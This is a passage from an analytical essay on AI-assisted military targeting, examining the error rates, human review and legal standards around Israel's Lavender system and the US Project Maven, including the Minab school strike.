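The officers checked people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90% appears to be a positive predictive value. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

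To make so few errors, Lavender would have had to be very good at clearing civilians. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a copy of a 2025 +972 report, describes an Israeli intelligence list of 47,653 people considered active in the two military wings, about 2% of Gaza's population. If Lavender correctly marked 33,300 of them and wrongly marked 3,700 other people, it found 70% of the operatives and misidentified only 0.16% of everyone else. A false positive rate of 1% would have produced more than 22,000 errors. Women and children are easy to exclude, but even among the roughly 600,000 adult men, 3,700 errors would be a false positive rate of only about 0.7%. An army that intercepts much of a population's communications might achieve this, but showing that it had would take better evidence than one sample.

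Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. If the officers checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A bigger problem is how the reviewers decided who was an operative. If they relied on the same intercepted messages as Lavender, messages from a phone's previous owner could have misled them too. They may also have used a loose definition. One person who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Suppose a tenth of the people the reviewers judged correctly marked were civil defence workers or others who took no part in fighting. The same output would then include about 7,000 wrongly marked people, or 19%, instead of 3,700.

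The threshold also moved. One officer said that the number of marked people kept changing with how broadly the army defined an operative, and that a broader definition brought in more police and civil defence workers. Suppose the army checks its sample when the system marks 20,000 people, of whom 10% are civilians. It then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 40% are civilians:

| | People marked | Civilians among them | Share |
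|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added later | 17,000 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Total | 37,000 | 8,800 | 24% |

An officer who still quoted the 10% would be badly wrong about the whole group, and even more wrong about someone just added. Abraham doesn't report how the errors changed with the threshold.

Phones create a similar problem. An officer said that during the war people in Gaza change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 marked people have a phone that recently changed hands, and that the system is wrong about 64 of these and 36 of the other 900. Its overall error rate is still 10%, but a mark based on one of those phones is probably wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

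Even when Lavender correctly marks someone as an operative, a strike may miss them. Abraham and Szor say that in many cases the target was not in the house. If the identification were right 90% of the time and the location 80% of the time, and the errors were unrelated, 72% of strikes would hit a house with an operative inside.

### Why deaths may not correct the labels

Killing someone in an air strike doesn't show whether Lavender marked them correctly, because a fighter killed in bed may look the same as a civilian.

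If the army records every marked person as a fighter, every mark will look correct in its records. Suppose it kills 100 marked men, ten of them civilians, and lists all 100 as dead operatives. The system's apparent error rate is then zero. If several of those ten were civil defence workers and developers train the next version on the list, that version will be more likely to mark civil defence workers. This resembles the feedback in predictive policing, except that here a wrong label may never be corrected.

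The officers told Abraham that the army had dropped its usual post-strike check for junior targets, so they did not know whether the intended target had died. The IDF says it does assess the results of its strikes, including harm to civilians, and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. It has not said in how many of these incidents it found that the target was not a fighter.

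Independent records can help check a prediction, but only if they were not made to justify the strike. According to the sources, the intelligence list in the AURDIP copy was based on the armed groups' own internal documents, though journalists could not verify the documents. By May 2025 the list recorded about 8,900 of the named operatives as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted 52,928 deaths by then, Common Dreams reports, so the named operatives made up about 17% of the dead. This percentage is not Lavender's positive predictive value, because the dead include bystanders and people killed in ground fighting, and some may have been fighters whom the army couldn't name.

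Supporters of Israel have used Hamas death notices as evidence. Aizenberg55 (2026), a commentator on X, argued that the notices show that more than 100 strikes on homes had hit fighters, including one that early reports said had killed only civilians. But Hamas publishes no notices about people who were never members. The notices can therefore reveal fighters who were mistaken for civilians, but not civilians who were mistaken for fighters, so they can't be used to measure an error rate.

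### How certain must an attacker be?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one (Article 50). Those who plan an attack must also "do everything feasible" to verify that its targets are not civilians (Article 57). Israel has not joined the treaty, but the IDF says it distinguishes fighters from civilians and takes precautions in accordance with international law.

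Neither article states how much doubt is too much. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after all the available information has been assessed. An international criminal tribunal that tried a Bosnian Serb general asked whether a reasonable person in the attacker's position could have believed that the victim was a combatant. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army accuses of taking part in hostilities, and an independent investigation after the attack.

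Lawyers also disagree about who is a fighter. The IDF regards any member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only members whose continuous role is to fight lose their protection as civilians. Under that narrower definition, Lavender could correctly mark someone as a member whom the army is not allowed to attack.

An average error rate can be evidence about one person. If an officer knows only that Lavender marked a man, and that 90% of such marks are right, it is sensible to be 90% confident that this one is right. Every army acts on uncertain information, and a defender of Lavender could say that soldiers in a firefight are often less sure.

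But whether an attack is lawful also depends on what else the attacker could have found out. An officer planning to bomb a sleeping man usually has some time to check, which a soldier under fire may not. According to Abraham, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a mark. If that intelligence was available and would have shown that the man's phone had recently changed hands, an officer who didn't look at it hadn't done everything feasible, however accurate the system was on average. The accuracy rate may help show that a system is worth consulting, but it can't replace a check on the individual.

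In an interview by Kurz (2026), *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That conclusion is persuasive if the army used the system as the officers described, but it would be much harder to defend if analysts examined each person independently, as the IDF says its rules require.

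### What a 20-second check adds

A check is useful if civilians fail it more often than fighters do. The effect on the odds that a marked man is a fighter is:

odds after = odds before × (share of fighters who pass) / (share of civilians who pass)

If 90% of the people marked are fighters, the odds that a marked person is a fighter are 9 to 1. Suppose all the fighters are men, and so are 90% of the wrongly marked civilians. Confirming that a target is male raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The check catches the women who were wrongly marked but provides almost no evidence about whether a particular man is a fighter.

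An analyst who read the intelligence carefully might pass 95% of the fighters and only 30% of the civilians. The odds that a person who passed was a fighter would then rise to 28.5 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If this took an hour for each of 37,000 people, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need 46 days, and the army could also have struck fewer people.

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes a "Bayesian virtue epistemology" for weapons and the people who work with them. Roughly, they should adjust their confidence as evidence arrives, and a success counts in their favour only if it comes from competence and not luck. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since people approve the strikes, but the idea also applies to those people. An officer who approves every marked man will be right 90% of the time if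 the system is, but all of that success comes from the system. The officer who spoke of 20 seconds similarly said that he had no added value apart from being a stamp of approval.

### How the stakes raise the evidence required

A 90% chance that a man is a fighter may be enough to justify watching him, because the watchers can stop if they are wrong, whereas a strike on his home can't be undone.

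Philosophers disagree about why the stakes matter. Some hold that high stakes can change whether a person is justified in believing something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Others think the belief is equally justified whether an officer plans to watch a man or bomb him, but that bombing him requires stronger grounds. On either view, the officer should look for more evidence before approving a strike.

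The rule from the Chicago case needs another term here, C, for the expected harm to bystanders. With p for the chance that the mark is right, B for the benefit of killing a fighter and H for the harm of killing the wrong man:

p × B > (1 − p) × H + C

The family in the house suffers the same harm, C, whether or not the man was marked correctly. Suppose the army bombs ten marked men at home and 15 bystanders die each time, the lower of the limits that the officers reported. If Lavender is 90% accurate, on average one of the ten men is a civilian, and 150 other civilians also die. Raising the accuracy to 99% would spare about one person. The IDF denies that any such limit existed, but the calculation shows how little we can learn from an accuracy figure about the harm a strike does.

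The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military advantage, so it does not simply add up harms and benefits. It also bars strikes whose expected harm to bystanders is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Killing a junior operative usually brings less advantage than killing a commander, so it can justify less harm to bystanders.

### The case for such systems, and how to test it

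People also misidentify targets. Two days before Abraham's article appeared, Israeli drone strikes killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, and the army's own inquiry found that officers had wrongly believed there were gunmen in the convoy. Grief and anger may make such errors more likely. One of Abraham's sources said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

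The IDF told the Washington Post, in a statement that the NZ Herald reprinted, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The claim about accuracy could be true, since an analyst who can see all the intelligence about a person in one place may notice a contradiction that would be hard to spot across separate files. But the IDF has published no figures that would let anyone check.

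A system with a lower error rate could still make more mistakes if it marks more targets. Suppose that analysts working alone identify 1,000 targets and get 15% wrong, while a system marks 37,000 and gets 10% wrong. The analysts make 150 errors and the system makes 3,700, so comparing error rates alone would be incomplete. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that even if AI makes each strike more precise, it creates the conditions for many more strikes. He notes that by its own count the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The government also wanted a much larger campaign, so these numbers don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

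A fair test would have analysts and the system assess the same people without seeing each other's answers. Investigators would compare both sets of answers with evidence that neither had used, such as membership records that troops captured later. They would need to report errors for each range of scores, for people whose phones had changed hands, and for each definition of an operative. They would also need to know how often analysts rejected the system's marks and how often those rejections were correct. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest that the human check was a formality, unless the marks were almost always correct.

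The legal scholar Ashley Deeks anticipated much of this in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). She expected armed forces to adopt predictive algorithms like those courts and police already used, and urged them to learn from the disputes over reliability, transparency and lawful use. She also warned of a "double black box", in which an opaque algorithm guides an operation that is itself secret. The IDF may have good reason to hide which signals identify a fighter, since fighters who knew them could avoid them. That reason applies much less to an error rate, or to the number of marks that analysts rejected.

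## Project Maven: from Somalia to the Minab school strike

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to help find targets. It began in 2017 with software that spots vehicles and people in drone footage, and it now includes a platform on which commanders plan strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the site as part of a naval base, and a system that processes such a record without error can still send a missile to the wrong place.

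### The two parts of Maven

The older part of Maven is computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Intelligence analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven's engineers trained models to go through the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. They trained the first models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

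The newer part, the Maven Smart System, comes from the software company Palantir. It puts data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen. In a demonstration described by KTVZ, Stanley showed how the software identifies a possible target and queues it for military leaders to consider, work that had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also used the system to help choose weapons in that war. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside the system. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with the system to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

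When an image model labels a shape as a truck, it is making a prediction, and developers can measure how often such predictions are right. But if the Maven Smart System shows a building as a naval facility, it may just be displaying what someone entered in a database years ago, and testing the image model wouldn't reveal whether that entry is still true.

### How accurate the detection was

The few public accuracy figures for Maven come mainly from the journalist Katrina Manson. According to her 2026 book, the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these numbers from an article in The Intercept, which does not say that they apply to Somalia. In 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne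 Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow.

Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the current software's accuracy. No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but gave no error rates. The claim may well be true, but the older figures show why the Pentagon would need to test the software in each kind of terrain and weather.

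"Detection accuracy" is also ambiguous. It could mean the share of real vehicles that a model finds or the share of its detections that are correct, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

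One of the men inside, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but that didn't show whether fighters were inside. If the software detects vehicles with fighters and vehicles with civilians equally well, a detection doesn't change the odds that a vehicle carries fighters. Similarly, Israeli officers learned little about whether a target was a fighter by checking that he was male. If one in 20 vehicles on such a road carries fighters, then even after a perfect detection there is only a 5% chance that this one does. The raid may have been a reason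 for more suspicion, since fighters might have been coming to help al-Baghdadi. But the commander would be inferring that from the situation, not from the detection, and the vehicle could also have been carrying civilians away from the gunfire.

Detection is more informative when an object's appearance shows its purpose. A correctly identified tank is almost certainly military, though the picture may not show whose it is, whereas an ordinary car or van could belong to anyone.

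Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm if the ability to identify people doesn't improve with it. If the software had missed Barakat's vehicle too, he might have got home. The same software could also protect civilians by showing a commander that a car is about to enter the strike area, so the outcome depends on what people do between the detection and the attack.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

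Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used, in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of the alleged American strikes that Airwars had recorded in the two years before and after that date. The numbers, as Bot Mutiny reports them, were:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
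| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

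The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few cases, a gap this large would not be surprising even if nothing about the strikes had changed.

But other things did change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths without new software.

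The campaign also kept growing. Forever Wars' *The Largest and Bloodiest U.S. Battlefield in 2025?* (2025) lists 35 American drone strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Its total for the two years after Maven's arrival is 110, compared with Airwars' 153. Airwars' count is probably higher partly because it includes alleged strikes that the US never declared. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the Airwars data an important source but warns that broad criteria risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States on such a crowded battlefield.

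The death counts depend on the criteria too. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, including only incidents where Airwars rated the reporting as fair or the US had confirmed the harm. The new comparison includes at least 104 deaths in four years, so it must draw on weaker reports or newer evidence. American forces had confirmed five civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

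Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so if it worked, it may still have led to some of the additional strikes. Separating its effect from that of the looser rules would require a comparison with a similar campaign that had the same rules but no Maven, or a list of the strikes to which the software contributed.

The military may not have such a list. Airwars asked US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, about a strike that killed a civilian named Abdul-Rahman. CENTCOM first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said it had no way of knowing whether this was one of 85 strikes that an official had described as AI-assisted. If the military doesn't record which strikes used a tool, it can't calculate the tool's error rate.

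Shabibi acknowledges most of these limits and says it is close to impossible to establish AI's role from the available cases. He is right to draw the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline on the Airwars version, which says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", could lead readers to infer that AI caused the increase.

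### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a base of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings. It also had a website and had been active online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

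Counts of the dead differ:

- A United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Iranian state media gave 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.
- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*.
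- In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, gave a minimum of 165 civilians, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) a minimum of 175 people.

By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to officials who spoke to several news organisations. The New York Times reported that the military had probably used outdated targeting data. According to Just Security, the data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still coded the school building as a military target.

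Later reports suggest that an American government analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them. Investigators found that the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this had directly contributed to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If the sources are right, the officials who relied on the records had reason to doubt them, even if nobody had told them about this particular building.

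The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official told CNN that the release was delayed because failures going back years had to be examined. In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had obtained evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

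### What is known about AI's part

In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The public still has no official answer, and unofficial accounts seem to conflict.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. But Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Officials said the investigation had identified four failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

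All of these accounts could be true. Maven may have recommended the site because the database listed it as a naval facility, and an officer may have approved it for the same reason. In that case, people caused the error by not updating the record, and the software repeated it.

The strike might also have happened without any AI. Outdated records contributed to a mistaken strike in 1999, years before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

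It is harder to tell whether Maven made anyone less likely to catch the error. To answer that, investigators would have to publish how long the reviewers spent reviewing the site, whether they could see the age of the record, and whether Claude or another model had ranked or summarised it. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

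### Would an explanation have revealed the error?

Suppose Maven ranked the school highly and an officer asked why. An accurate account of the system's reasoning might have been that the database classed the building as a naval facility and that it stood next to other naval buildings. Both reasons would have made the officer more confident.

As with the face classifier, an explanation is better at revealing errors in the model itself, for example if an image model had mistaken the school for a barracks because of its roof shape.

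What the officer needed at Minab was the record's provenance, which means where a piece of information came from, who last checked it, and when. Three possible faults show the difference:

| Fault | What an explanation of the output would show | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a picture | Possibly, the misleading part of the picture | Testing the model on pictures with known contents |
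| The record is out of date | That the system relied on the record | The date of the last check, or a new picture |
| A correction is in another system | Nothing, because the system never received it | Connecting the two systems |

Reports about Minab point to the second and third. No account so far suggests that an image model misread a picture of the school.

A record can become wrong without anyone making a new mistake. If a share r of sites changes use each year and nobody checks them, the share of correct records that remain correct after t years is:

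share still correct = (1 − r)^t

If r is 1%, about 10% of the records will be wrong after ten years. A test of the database when it was new would have missed these errors, just as an old validation study can't show that a risk score still works on today's defendants.

Showing the date of each record would help only if people acted on it. If most records in a database are old, reviewers will soon ignore a warning that appears on almost every target, and according to CNN, officials had already ignored several warnings. Strictly requiring a recent picture of any building before anyone can approve a strike on it would be safer. Someone would still have to examine the picture without assuming what it shows, since a reviewer who expects a naval base may mistake a playground for a parade ground.

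### The Pentagon's case, and what speed leaves out

Stanley told Congress in May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He did not mention Minab, and said that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users.

The case for the system has some merit. Tired analysts make mistakes when they switch between disconnected screens, and a shared platform should prevent them from missing a note in an unconnected system. In Task & Purpose, retired general Joseph Votel supports using AI to select targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people can. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

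The number of targets struck and the time taken to strike them measure output, not accuracy. Both figures would be the same if one target in a hundred were a school. Even at one error per thousand, 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes. Showing that the system works would require knowing what share of the struck sites were correctly identified in the records, and the same share for earlier campaigns.

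Speed also matters more against some targets than others. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a slow check can mean losing it. The school in Minab had been in the same place for years, and the military could have checked the site long before the war.

Such checks would be practical. If an analyst took half an hour to compare old and new pictures of each of 13,000 sites, the work would take 6,500 hours, or just over eight days for a hundred analysts working eight hours a day. The total would be higher in practice, because the military keeps records on many sites that it never attacks, and some would need more than a picture. Still, the checks would cost little compared with the war, and analysts could begin with the oldest records and the buildings closest to homes.

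Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If planning gets a hundred times faster but checking doesn't, the people who check must either slow the process or check each target less thoroughly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports that warning, because an officer can approve a target in good faith and have no way of knowing that the record is wrong.

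### Reliability and human control

Anthropic had its own dispute with the Pentagon about how the military could use its models. In February 2026 Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

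That statement doesn't cover helping people find targets, which Claude was reportedly doing in Iran. A developer can consistently hold that a model is too unreliable to fire a weapon but good enough to assist someone who checks its work. But that position depends on the checking, and a developer may know little about how much checking an army does.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress in a letter for a law that keeps humans in control of lethal decisions. The letter quoted Vice President Vance as saying that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. The retired general David Deptula likewise draws the line between AI that supports the process of attacking a target and AI that controls it. Such a law would be worth having for autonomous weapons, but if Petraeus is right, the strike on Minab would have complied with it.

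CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could work well. Software that compares satellite pictures from different years might have flagged the new wall in Minab, and a language model that searched the web might have found the school's website. But the verifying system must use evidence that the original record didn't rely on, because a model that consults the same database will confirm the same mistake. Before relying on the system, CENTCOM could test it on a list that includes sites known to have changed and count how many it catches.
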